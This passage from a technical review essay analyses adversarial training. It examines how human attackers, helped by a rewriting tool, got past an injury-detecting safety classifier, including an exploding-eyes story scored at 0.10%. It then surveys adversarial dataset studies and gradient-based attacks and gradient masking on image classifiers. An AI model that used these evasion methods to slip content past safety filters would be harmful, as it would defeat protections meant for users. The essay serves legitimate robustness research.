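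First, the classifier still missed blatant injuries. Using the rewriting software, a member of the team took around 40 minutes to produce a story in which a man's eyes explode and "he died instantly". The story has some quiet talk of flowers and a garden before this, and the man snaps out a list of patrol vehicles and night-time spying before he dies. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which is below the threshold. The paper's appendix has a similar text, in which a man's heart explodes, that took a researcher about an hour to find. The contractors' attacks had mostly been indirect, so neither their training data nor their final attack gave much information about failures like these.

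The team did not report how the earlier versions scored these two stories, so it is unknown whether the baseline would have missed them. In a comment under the post, Quintin Pope described giving the exploding-eyes story to GPT-3. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but correctly when told to go through the text step by step. This is a little indirect evidence that retraining did not cause the failure, since an unrelated model missed the same injury. But it is only one story, and GPT-3 may have been poor at the task when asked directly.

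The other finding was that the classifier had not really learned its adversarial training data. dmz raised the threshold from about 0.2% to 50%, so that the classifier rejected a text only if it rated an injury as more likely than not. At that setting it passed as safe more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set, although people had labelled 79% of those in the training set as positive. (The paper gives 62%. The higher figure probably includes texts marked "Unsure", which the team treated as injurious in training.) dmz thought the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

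At the strict threshold, however, the same classifier missed very few of the held-back rewrites. The two results are compatible because a score can rise above 0.2% and still be far below 50%. If training raises a text's score from 0.1% to 1%, the filter blocks an attack that used to work, but the classifier still rates the text as almost certainly harmless. The last version's resistance to earlier attacks seems to have come largely from small shifts like this.

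dmz blamed the weak result partly on the contractors' instructions. The team had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they naturally moved towards cases that were barely injuries at all. The team had also updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. A contractor with a trick that worked could use it again and again, where frequent retraining would have closed it off and forced a search for something else. Ziegler had told Filan much the same a month earlier. The contractors had a handful of strategies, and the gains were against the kinds of attack that the team had trained on.

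### Recognising attacks instead of injuries

dmz's most damaging suspicion in the reassessment was that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot "telltale signs" of the attacks. If so, the classifier would be more likely to flag texts that looked like the contractors' work, but no better at detecting injuries elsewhere.

The odd phrasing left by rewriting one word at a time could explain this. In the attack on the binoculars story, a character says he "Can't hardly process it" and talks about what will happen if he should "perchance encounter" someone. In the training data, 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites were injurious, compared with 10% of ordinary texts. A network could therefore reduce its training error by raising the score of anything worded like this, even if it could not detect injuries. With a threshold of 0.2%, a slight rise in the score would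 be enough to block the text.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that contractors can find 1,000 injurious texts that the baseline misses, and 700 of them contain odd wording. The last version learns to block the odd wording and nothing else. It still misses the other 300, which the baseline also missed. Forward transfer is 30% and backward transfer is 100%, the same as if retraining had taught the classifier to recognize 70% of the injuries it used to miss. Attacks also take longer to find. Yet someone who described an injury in natural prose would get past the last version as easily as past the first.

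Even if the last version only recognised the contractors' style, its remaining failures would be old ones, as Ziegler and colleagues concluded. But we can't infer a general repair from the last version's resistance, because a cross-version matrix looks the same whether a network has learned about injuries or about attackers.

Other results from the experiment help to judge how far dmz's suspicion is right. In its favour, the versions performed about equally well on ordinary stories even when the team tried much looser thresholds, up to 10%. At the strict thresholds the baseline missed so little that there was hardly anything to improve. At loose ones it missed more, and a network that had become better at understanding injuries should have pulled ahead. None did. (The later versions had also given up some ordinary training data, which may have cancelled a small gain.)

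Two results suggest that the classifier learned more than the marks left by the software. The +manual and +paraphrases versions had never trained on a tool-assisted rewrite, but each was harder to attack with the software than the version before it. And when contractors worked without the software, the last version still took about twice as long to beat as the baseline. The retraining must have taught the classifier something that carried over from one method of attack to another. It could have been a better grasp of indirect descriptions of injury, or the habits of the contractors, who seem to have used similar tricks with and without the software.

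The experiment produced texts that could have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Labellers judged 16% of the final rewrites harmless. If the last version had learned to treat a style as a sign of injury, it should block an unusually high share of the harmless rewrites that contractors had written to attack the baseline. The comparison would need care, because the filter might block a harmless text that came close to describing an injury, whatever its style.

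dmz's own remedy was more rounds of retraining. Once the classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, attackers can succeed only with texts that look ordinary, and training on those should teach it about injuries. The team did not try this on the injury filter. It turned instead to simple tasks in which a program can check every answer, which made each round much faster. Continuing with the filter, dmz explained in reply to a reader, would have meant starting almost from scratch.

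### Doubtful labels and chance differences between models

Through a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels, labellers could not mark the final rewrites as "Unsure". They had to choose yes or no, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that many borderline texts ended up as injuries. Labellers also disagreed with each other on 351 adversarial examples, or 10.2%, before a third person decided. (The percentage implies about 3,440 examples, so it must cover more than the final 1,584.)

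Wrongly labelled borderline texts exaggerate backward transfer, and the problem may be worst for the last version. One researcher rated ten attacks on each version for how blatant the injury was, without knowing which version each attack was for, and attacks on the more heavily trained versions tended to get lower ratings. In the worst of the ten for the baseline, a character loses his only hand, while in the worst for the last version, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. The lower ratings may mean that blatant failures had become harder to find, which would be good news, but they also mean that the attacks the inference depends on include more texts that people could reasonably call harmless.

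A rough calculation suggests that the inference still holds despite this. Near the end of the collection of training data, labellers marked 70% of rewrites as injurious, 20% as "Unsure" and 10% as harmless. If the final rewrites were similar, labellers marked about 14 of those 20 percentage points as injurious once the "Unsure" option was removed, which makes a sixth of the supposed attacks doubtful. If 90% of the attacks on the last version also fooled the baseline, including every doubtful one, the clear attacks transferred at a rate of 88%. Even if half the attacks were doubtful, that rate would be 80%. Poor labels could therefore hide a moderate number of new failures, but they could not make most failures look old if most were new.

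Random variation in training is a greater problem for the apparent repairs. Contractors usually stopped once a text's score was just under the threshold, so a slightly different network might block the same text by chance. The last version would then seem to have repaired failures that a retrained baseline would also have avoided. Random variation also reduces backward transfer, so it can't explain why backward transfer was high.

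The team could have measured this effect with models it had already trained. For each version, it trained 25 models, using five random seeds and five learning rates, and chose the one that did best on the validation data. Contractors attacked only that model, and Ziegler and colleagues report no reseeded control. Running the other 24 baseline models on the attacks made for the baseline would have shown how many of those attacks failed by chance, without requiring any new attacks or labels.

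## Language datasets built in rounds against successive models

Between 2019 and 2021, several teams built language datasets through rounds of human attack and retraining. Most tested every version on every round's examples, so their results contain cross-version matrices, although they did not present them that way. In the two studies that show results in both directions, later versions resisted many of the earlier attacks and earlier versions failed on most of the later ones, much as in the Redwood experiment. But some of that resistance comes from chance differences between training runs. In a third study, retraining the attacked model on the same data with a different random seed defeated 11% to 20% of the attacks.

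Dinan, Humeau and colleagues trained a detector of offensive chat messages in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), and Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues trained one for hate speech in *Learning from the Worst* (2020). *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) and *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) are about natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a statement. The fifth study, *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), is about question answering.

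| Study | Task | Rounds | Attackers | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Offensive messages | 3, then 1 with conversations | Crowdworkers | 1,000 offensive messages per round, then 3,000 |
| Nie and colleagues | Inference | 3 | Crowdworkers | About 169,000 examples, many of which fooled no model |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Hate speech | 4 | 20 trained annotators | 41,255 entries, 54% hateful |
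| Bartolo and colleagues | Question answering | One attack on each of 3 separate models | Crowdworkers | 36,000 questions |
| Wallace and colleagues | Inference on ten passages | 20 | Crowdworkers | 11,000 examples, of which 6,911 passed checks |

All five used networks of that period, mostly BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current language models.

### A worked matrix for offensive messages

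Dinan and colleagues began with A0, a BERT network trained on toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but A0 marked as safe. The team trained A1 on most of the first 1,000 successes and set 100 aside for testing. Crowdworkers then attacked A1, and later A2, in the same way. From the second round on, a message counted only if both A0 and the newest version marked it as safe.

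The paper gives the share of offensive test messages that each version caught. Subtracting from 100% gives the share it missed.

| | Round 1, attacks on A0 | Round 2, attacks on A1 | Round 3, attacks on A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 100% | 100% (by rule) | 100% (by rule) |
| A1 | 30% | 100% | 78% |
| A2 | 19% | 43% | 100% |
| A3 | 14% | 41% | 50% |

Forward transfer is low for the first round and falls with each version, from 30% to 14%, but it is higher for the later rounds. A3 still missed half of the held-back messages from round 3, even after training on 800 others from that round. Later attacks seem harder to learn from, perhaps because the workers had used up the simple ones. Only 1.2% of the round 3 messages contained a swear word, and almost 10% contained "not".

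The resistance depended on training with attacks. The team also trained a model, S3, on the same number of offensive messages, but these were written by people who weren't trying to fool a model. S3 missed 42% of the attacks in round 1, 80% in round 2 and 92% in round 3. More ordinary data would therefore have fixed many of A0's failures from round 1, but few of the failures found in later rounds.

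Backward transfer is harder to interpret because the rule about A0 fixes two of the three relevant cells at 100%. Only the third, A1 on round 3, could vary. A1 missed 78 of the 100 messages that fooled A2 (95% interval about 69% to 85%), so most of the failures that workers found in A2 were already present in A1.

The other 22 messages all fooled A0, as the rules required. A1 then caught them, but A2 missed them again, so they count as undone repairs. A2 had trained on everything A1 had, so it is not obvious why it lost these repairs. The cause may be chance, since the workers had picked out messages that A2 in particular happened to miss.

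A log of the workers' submissions makes it possible to get around the rule for A0. In round 2, 31.1% of submitted messages fooled both A0 and A1, while 0.6% fooled A1 alone, so 98% of the messages that fooled A1 also fooled A0. The same calculation for A2 gives 96%. These figures make A1 and A2 look a little better than they should, because A0 missed most of what the workers wrote, including 80% of the messages that A2 caught. The log also counts every submission, whether or not it was actually offensive.

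### Harmless messages and a new kind of attack

The later versions also blocked more harmless text. The team set each version's threshold to maximize F1, a score that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of blocked messages that are offensive, and did not hold false positives constant. On the Wikipedia comments, the published figures imply that A0 blocked about 14 harmless comments for every 100 offensive ones in the test set. The number rose to 23 for A1, 31 for A2 and 35 for A3. Some of the resistance in the matrix must come from this greater tendency to block, but the tables do not show how much.

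Attacking became harder over the three rounds, with workers' average score falling from 4.56 points out of 5 against A0 to 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. Then the team let workers write replies to a conversation, and the average against A3 rose to 2.89. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself, but not as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt himself. About 98% of the replies that got past A3 also got past A0, so retraining had not created these failures. Workers could not have found them in the first three rounds, which allowed only single messages.

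### How many attacks fail by chance

Bartolo and colleagues measured the role of chance. Their crowdworkers read a passage and wrote questions about it until the model gave a wrong answer. They did this with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. None of the models was a retrained version of another.

The team then trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of the attackers' questions exactly right. On the test questions, the retrained models got an average of 11.6% exactly right for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. A second set of questions gave similar results, from 10.7% to 19.7%.

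Retraining a model with only a new random seed repairs nothing, but it will still appear to repair between a tenth and a fifth of the failures. After 10,000 questions written against RoBERTa were added to its training data, the model answered 34.7% of such questions exactly right. That is a gain of 34.7 percentage points over the original model but 18.6 over copies trained with another seed, so nearly half of the apparent repair was chance. BiDAF answered 14.4% exactly right after adversarial training, hardly better than the 11.6% from a new seed alone.

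Chance alone could explain the 22 undone repairs. Retraining with only a new seed let BERT answer 19% of the questions that had beaten it, and Dinan and colleagues also used BERT. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and they did not report a reseeded control (the same version trained again with another seed). The repairs in the matrix are harder to attribute to chance, because A1 caught 70% of the attacks on A0, far more than a new seed is likely to achieve.

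### One-way transfer without adversarial training

Bartolo and colleagues also tested all three models on all three sets of questions before any model had trained on an attack. The table shows the share of questions each model failed to answer exactly right, averaged over ten training runs.

| | Attacks on BiDAF | Attacks on BERT | Attacks on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 88% | 91% | 92% |
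| BERT | 54% | 76% | 83% |
| RoBERTa | 51% | 69% | 84% |

(The diagonal is below 100% because these are new copies. The BERT copies did somewhat better here than in the seed experiment, for reasons the paper does not give.)

BERT resists nearly half of the attacks on BiDAF, while BiDAF fails on 91% of the attacks on BERT. Neither model was trained on adversarial questions, and the difference arises because BERT is a better model. If they were two versions of one classifier, the same results would look like a successful round of adversarial training. One-way transfer may show that most of the later model's failures were already present in the earlier one, but it is evidence that adversarial training helped only if the two versions are otherwise alike.

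Nie and colleagues changed networks in this way. Their workers read a passage and wrote a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open, trying to make the model choose the wrong label. They attacked BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3.

BERT got every test example from round 1 wrong, by design. After training on that round's data, it still got 56% wrong. RoBERTa, trained only on the same non-adversarial examples as the original BERT, got 52% wrong. Switching to RoBERTa therefore fixed slightly more of the failures than training BERT on about 17,000 new examples.

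### Both directions in Adversarial NLI

Comparing the RoBERTa versions with each other is fairer because they differ only in how many rounds of attacks they trained on. The table shows their error rates.

| RoBERTa trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 46% | 76% | 78% |
| The same plus round 1 (attacked in round 2) | 31% | 81% | 78% |
| The same plus rounds 1 and 2 (attacked in round 3) | 29% | 56% | 80% |
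| The same plus all three rounds | 26% | 51% | 56% |

The attacked versions fail on 81% and 80% of the examples from their own rounds, instead of 100%, because the workers faced an ensemble. The team trained several copies of each version with different seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so any single copy gets some of the resulting examples right. These two rates therefore serve as a reseeded control, showing how often the attacks succeed against a model with the same training as the one attacked.

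Against that standard, backward transfer is nearly as high as it could be. On the round 3 examples, the attacked version had an error rate of 80%, and the two earlier versions had 78%. On round 2, the figures are 81% and 76%. Forward transfer is lower, because each round's examples become much easier once a version has trained on that round. Error rates on rounds 1 and 2 keep falling as the team adds data, so old failures show no sign of returning. But these rates are averages over 1,000 or more examples, so they could fall even if a few dozen old failures returned, as long as more were repaired.

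The repairs in rounds 2 and 3 may come largely from the model learning cues in the statements alone. With three equally common labels, guessing gives an error rate of 67%, and the best RoBERTa version still had error rates of 51% in round 2 and 56% in round 3. The team also trained a RoBERTa model on the statements without the passages. Its error rates were almost as low, at 54% and 57%, even though the task can't be done properly without the passage.

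Nie and colleagues took this as a measure of how hard the examples are. It also means that the full model could have made nearly all of its progress on these rounds by learning workers' phrasing habits, which might include using more negation when writing a contradiction. dmz had the same suspicion about the injury filter, and here we have a number for it.

The team guarded against one form of the problem by having some workers write only test examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on these examples was 49.7%, compared with 53.7% on the whole test set, so the model had not merely learned the style of particular workers. This check would not detect habits that all the workers shared.

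Finding failures also took longer in rounds 2 and 3 than in round 1. The average time to a confirmed success rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2. It fell to 284 in round 3, but that round added news, fiction and other kinds of text, and the average for its Wikipedia passages alone was 337 seconds. By this measure, the second retraining made the model little or no harder to fool, though the workers may have become more skilled.

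### Hate speech over four rounds

The hate-speech matrix is less informative because it measures only one direction properly. Vidgen and colleagues began with M1, a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from existing datasets. Annotators attacked M1 in round 1, M2 in round 2, and so on. The table gives F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, so higher is better.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
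|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| M3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Later versions clearly do better on the early rounds. Earlier versions also do worse on each later round than the version under attack, which is what nested failure sets would produce. But the test sets include entries that fooled no model as well as successful attacks, and half of the material from round 2 onwards is small edits that reverse an entry's label, written without feedback from the model. In round 4, only 27.7% of entries fooled M4. The scores imply that M1 gets roughly 39% of the round 4 test set wrong and M4 roughly 24%. Those errors could be on entirely different entries, so the table is not enough to calculate backward transfer.

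In one comparison, training on the first round of attacks looks as if it made the model worse. On the round 3 test set, M2 scores 62.9 and M1 scores 66.1. But on a second sample from the same round, which the team used for tuning, M2 leads by 66.5 to 58.2. Everyone who wrote the tuning sample had also written training data, while about half of the test set came from annotators whose writing the model had never trained on. Plausibly, M2 had learned the habits of particular annotators, which didn't help with anyone else's writing. The improvement in M3 is better supported because it appears in both samples.

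M2 did have one new weakness. HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, includes harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. M2 labelled 67% of the harmless cases correctly, fewer than M1 had. The likely cause is the first round's data, which was 65% hateful and which the team counted five times over in training. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, and M4 got 93% of the harmless cases right. (HateCheck is not fully independent, because in round 2 the team gave annotators a list of weaknesses much like the ones it tests.)

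Vidgen and colleagues also trained models on data from a single round. A model trained only on round 4 scored 72.3 on round 1, while M2, M3 and M4 all scored above 90. Developers who train on the newest attacks and discard the old ones should therefore expect old failures to return.

The share of entries that the newest model misclassified fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3% in round 2 and 27.8% in round 3, then stayed level in round 4. It may have stopped falling because retraining was creating as many new failures as it repaired. Vidgen and colleagues point out that their annotators were also getting better at writing entries the model would misclassify, which would hide further progress.

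### Gains on ordinary data and on further attacks

These studies mostly found large gains on further attacks of the same kind and little or no gain on ordinary data. In *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa's accuracy on two standard test sets changed by less than half a percentage point after it trained on all three rounds. RoBERTa also did about the same on ordinary SQuAD questions after Bartolo and colleagues added the questions written against it to its training data (73.5% exactly right, compared with 73.2%). It did worse when they trained it only on 10,000 of those questions than when they trained it on 10,000 ordinary ones.

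The offensive-message detector improved on ordinary insults. A0 missed 42% of them, and A3 missed only 8%. S3, the model trained on ordinary insults, missed 15% but blocked far fewer harmless messages than A3 and had a higher F1. Ordinary data was therefore at least as useful as adversarial data for messages from people who are not trying to beat the filter.

The benefit may take more than a few rounds to appear, so Wallace and colleagues ran 20. They used only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote examples against a model that the team updated after every round, another wrote against a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Experts then wrote about 1,000 test examples, also without a model.

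For the first four rounds, the examples written without a model gave the best results on the experts' test. Their benefit then levelled off, and by round 20 the model trained on attacks against the updated versions made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on those examples. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the team judged them worth it.

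This is the best evidence in the group that adversarial data can help with examples that were not written to fool a model. But the benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two standard inference tests, the models from all three groups did about as well as the starting model.

Wallace and colleagues report that workers fooled the updated model less and less often, while their success against the unchanged one stayed roughly level. They do not report how each version did on each round's attacks, so we don't know how well attacks on one version work against earlier or later ones. Those results would be useful because 20 versions are enough to show whether failures return after several rounds, and three or four are too few. The team trained a model on the data up to each round, with five seeds for each, and has released its data and models, so someone could probably build the matrix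 of versions and attacks without collecting new attacks.

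## Automated attacks that transfer between standard and robust models

Most attacks in research on image classifiers come from programs that follow the classifier's gradients. These programs can easily attack thousands of images in every version, so sampling error matters much less than it does with human attackers. But gradient attacks can produce one-way transfer whether the later version's failures are new or were already present in the earlier version. Attacks made for other models have little effect on a hardened model, and attacks made for a hardened model are sometimes unusually good at fooling others.

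### How an attack carries over to another model

A neural network computes its loss through a series of simple functions. A program can apply the chain rule of calculus backwards through these functions to find how fast the loss changes with each pixel. Together these rates form the input gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A single-step attack uses this gradient to change the image once, and a many-step attack recomputes the gradient after each step.

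Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what happens when the attacker submits the altered image to a different model. Call the model that supplied the gradient the source, and the model that receives the image the target. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by roughly the dot product of δ and the target's input gradient. If the attacker limits the length of δ to ε, the best attack on the source points along the source's gradient, and the rise on the target is

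$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \delta \cdot g_T \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S \rVert} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here g_S and g_T are the input gradients of the source and target, and θ is the angle between them. The length of the source's gradient cancels out. Since the angle is the same in both directions, to this approximation any difference between forward and backward transfer must come from the lengths of the two gradients. If version 1's gradients are five times as long as version 2's, an attack of a given size raises the loss five times as much going backward as forward.

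Adversarial training tends to shorten gradients. By the same approximation, the worst loss an attacker can cause within ε is the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖. Min-max training minimises that worst loss, so it penalises long gradients around the training examples.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier has two input features, and both versions classify a particular input correctly. The attacker may move the input by a distance of at most 1, and an attack succeeds against a version if it raises that version's loss by more than 1. Version 1's loss gradient at this input is (1.4, 4.8), which has length 5. Version 2's is (1.2, 0), which has length 1.2. The best attack on version 1 moves the input by (0.28, 0.96), and the best attack on version 2 moves it by (1, 0). The dot product of a move and a version's gradient gives the rise in that version's loss.

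| | Attack made for version 1 | Attack made for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5.0, succeeds | 1.4, succeeds |
| Version 2 | 0.34, fails | 1.2, succeeds |

For this input, forward transfer is zero and backward transfer is 100%. This might suggest that version 2's remaining failures were all already present in version 1.

The conclusion is wrong. The permitted changes form a disc of radius 1. If both losses are exactly linear, version 1 fails on 37% of the disc and version 2 on 4%, so the retraining helped a lot. But version 1 was right on 42% of the area where version 2 fails. Those failures are new, and the attack never finds them because it always ends at (1, 0), which fools both versions.

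Although the matrix is correct about the attack that the program found, it is misleading about other failures nearby. A gradient attack samples failures very unevenly because, for each input, it returns whatever most increases the loss. A version with large gradients, such as version 1 here, will often fail on a strong attack made for a different model.

### One-way transfer from regularisation

A classifier can have short gradients without adversarial training. Demontis and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, regularising one member of each pair more strongly. Regularisation penalises complicated models, for example by keeping a network's weights small. They did this for five kinds of classifier that allow gradient attacks, including a small neural network. They trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images.

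For each kind, the strongly regularised classifier had shorter gradients and was harder to attack directly. Attacks made for it also fooled other classifiers more often, on average, than attacks made for the less regularised one. If the regularised classifier were the later version of a filter, a tester would probably see low forward and high backward transfer, even though neither version had trained on attacks.

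Demontis and colleagues attribute regularised models' advantage as sources to the shape of their loss. The length of the source's gradient cannot explain the advantage, because it cancels out. A weakly regularised model has a bumpy loss that changes a lot when the same model is trained on different data, so an attack may climb to a peak that exists only in that model. A smoother model has fewer such peaks, and its gradients are, on average, closer in direction to those of other models.

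### Transfer between ordinary and hardened image networks

Mądry and colleagues published an early set of transfer tables covering every pairing of three training methods: training on ordinary photographs, on single-step attacks and on seven-step attacks. The table below gives error rates for the smaller of their two network designs. The transferred attacks took seven steps, and the source and target networks always started from different random values, even when they were trained the same way.

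| Network attacked | Unaltered images | Attacks from an ordinary network | Attacks from a single-step-trained network | Attacks from a multi-step-trained network | Direct seven-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 28.2% | 98.8% |
| Single-step-trained | 12.6% | 33.7% | 59.7% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Multi-step-trained | 20.6% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 42.3% | 52.9% |

Attacks from ordinary and single-step-trained networks barely affected the multi-step-trained network, which got 20.6% of the images wrong without any attack. Attacks from another multi-step-trained network doubled its error rate to 42.3%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary network on attacks from the same source. Multi-step training helped against every source except networks trained the same way. In terms of the formula, two multi-step-trained networks both have short gradients, but these probably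 point in similar directions.

The attack sets include images on which the attack failed, so these rates are not forward and backward transfer. They give upper limits on both if we assume that networks with the same training are about equally easy to attack. Direct attacks made the multi-step-trained network wrong on 52.9% of images, while attacks made on a network of that kind made the ordinary network wrong on 28.2%. Backward transfer is therefore at most 53%, which it would reach only if all of the ordinary network's errors came from attacks that had succeeded on the network they were made on. For the larger network design, the limit is 41%. The same calculation limits forward transfer to 22% for the first design and 15% for the larger one.

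So about half or more of the failures the program found in the hardened network were not failures of the ordinary one. Some of these new failures occurred even without an attack, because the hardened network got 20.6% of unaltered images wrong and the ordinary one 7.3%, which means at least 13% of the images were new failures. By contrast, when people attacked language models, most attacks that worked on later versions also worked on earlier ones.

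### Robust models that yield stronger attacks

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) obtained nearly the opposite result in *Defense That Attacks*. For each of 36 network designs for classifying photographs, they trained a hardened counterpart to the ordinary version. To measure transfer, they made attacks for both versions of four small designs and ran them on both versions of eight larger ones. The table gives average error rates on 2,000 images. The rates for unaltered images are averages of their figures for the eight targets.

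| Source and target | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 22% | 67% | 45 points |
| Ordinary to hardened | 36% | 52% | 16 points |
| Hardened to ordinary | 22% | 73% | 52 points |
| Hardened to hardened | 36% | 87% | 51 points |

Attacks generated on robust networks did more than three times as much damage to standard networks as attacks generated on standard networks did to robust ones. Inherited failures cannot explain this difference, because none of the target networks was an earlier version of a network used to generate the attacks. The robust networks produced attacks that worked on most other networks. A tester who saw this pattern between two versions of one classifier could easily mistake it for evidence that the later version's failures were left over from the earlier one.

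Awad and colleagues think hardened networks rely on features that all good classifiers share. They applied integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to an answer, to a photograph of an ostrich. The hardened network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disturbs the ostrich's outline should confuse many networks, while disturbing a patch of background may confuse only one. The explanation is plausible, but a few illustrated examples are weak evidence for it.

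The size of the attacks probably explains much of the difference from the 2017 tables. Mądry and colleagues used the same limit for training and attack, 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Awad and colleagues trained with a limit of 2 and made the transferred attacks with a limit of 16. Direct attacks with a limit of 5 already reduced the accuracy of all their hardened networks to below 13%. At 16, the attacks exploited failures far beyond those the training was meant to repair, and they had much more room to disturb the features that networks share. The two studies also used different photographs and attack programs, which may account for some of the difference.

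In three of the four families of designs that supplied the sources, however, an ordinary source did better than a hardened one against an ordinary target from its own family. Attacks made for the ordinary DenseNet121 gave the larger ordinary DenseNet201 an error rate of 92%, compared with 88% for attacks made for the hardened DenseNet121. The EfficientNet and vision-transformer families showed the same reversal, but in the MobileNet family the hardened source did better (89%, compared with 79%). Versions of one classifier are even more alike than models from the same family, so the general advantage of hardened sources may not apply to them. Within the DenseNet family, attacks still transferred much better from hardened to ordinary models than in the other direction. Those made for the ordinary DenseNet121 gave the hardened DenseNet201 an error rate of only 53%.

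Backward transfer for image classifiers therefore depends heavily on the ε that the tester chooses. To learn about failures that the training should have repaired, the tester needs to use the same ε as in training. With a much larger ε, almost any hardened model is likely to show high backward transfer.

### Gradient masking

Training can also cause gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attacker but the failures remain. A single-step attack measures the gradient once, at the original image, and relies on the loss continuing to rise in that direction. A network trained only on such attacks can reach a low training loss by making the loss curve sharply near each image, so that the gradient no longer points to where the loss is high.

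*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) measured how much single-step and many-step attacks raised a network's loss as it trained on single-step attacks. Early in training, both raised the loss by similar amounts, but by the end, many-step attacks raised it far more. In a network trained on many-step attacks, the gap stayed small throughout.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) made the problem well known. According to *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), a model trained on single-step attacks appears to resist single-step attacks computed from its own gradients, but it is fooled by those made for another model. The tables from Mądry and colleagues contain a clear case. The next table shows error rates under single-step attacks, counting every attempted attack, including those that failed.

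| | Unaltered images | Attacks on an ordinary network | Attacks on a single-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| Single-step-trained | 12.6% | 35.8% | 9.1% |

The network trained on single-step attacks had a lower error rate on images attacked with its own gradients (9.1%) than on unaltered images (12.6%). Its error rate was 35.8% on attacks made for an ordinary network, and a direct seven-step attack succeeded every time.

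Suppose this network is version 2 in a cross-version matrix and the ordinary network is version 1. Masking then affects each cell differently.

- Version 1 on its own attacks is unaffected, since nobody used version 2 to make them.
- Version 2 on attacks made for version 1 is a fair test of those images. The attacker needed only version 1's gradients, and version 2 has no way to hide its answers. Forward transfer therefore keeps its meaning.
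- Version 2 on its own attacks is 100% in a normal matrix, which keeps only the successes. This conceals the problem completely. The signs of masking are a small attack set and a long search time, and both look like real robustness.
- Version 1 on attacks made for version 2 becomes unreliable. If masking has scrambled the direction of the gradient, cos θ is close to zero, the attacks act on version 1 much like random noise, and backward transfer falls. But the few attacks that succeed may mostly be images that both versions get wrong anyway, which would raise it.

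In a larger matrix, a masked version makes its own column unusable but leaves its row usable. We then can't use backward transfer from that version to tell whether its failures are old or new.

### Checking for masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the standard list of warning signs, each of which is a departure from how attacks should behave. Transferred attacks should not beat direct ones, because an attacker who can see a model's gradients can also do anything that an attacker without them can. Many-step attacks should do better than single-step attacks. Attacks should succeed more often as ε grows, reaching 100% when ε is unlimited. Random guessing should not find failures that the gradient attack missed.

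*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a large gap between a sensible single-step attack and stronger attacks is itself suspicious. It compares gradient attacks with a gradient-free attack. It reports signs of gradient masking in networks trained on large single-step attacks, in a network with deliberately clipped gradients, and in two published defences.

The multi-step-trained network passes these checks. Its error rate under direct attack rose from 48% with one step to 53% with seven and 56% with twenty, and no transferred attack raised it above 42%. For five images, Mądry and colleagues also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points and found no unusually strong attack. The adversarially trained network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014 does not pass, because transferred attacks fooled it more often than direct ones.

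Some classifiers, such as random forests, have no gradient, so gradient attacks can't be run on them directly. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output changes in jumps. Demontis and colleagues fooled random forests with attacks made for other classifiers. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a particular pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the transferred attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

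The remedy in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* is to train the network on attacks made for several other, fixed networks, so that it cannot weaken the attacks by distorting its own loss. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method works on large sets of photographs, but a single-step attack that starts with a small random move still gets past it. Mądry and colleagues add that a many-step attack reliably defeats such networks. Testers then face the opposite problem, because the network was trained on transferred attacks and forward transfer will make it look better than it is. Only a direct attack will show how easily it fails.

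### Attacks built from all earlier versions

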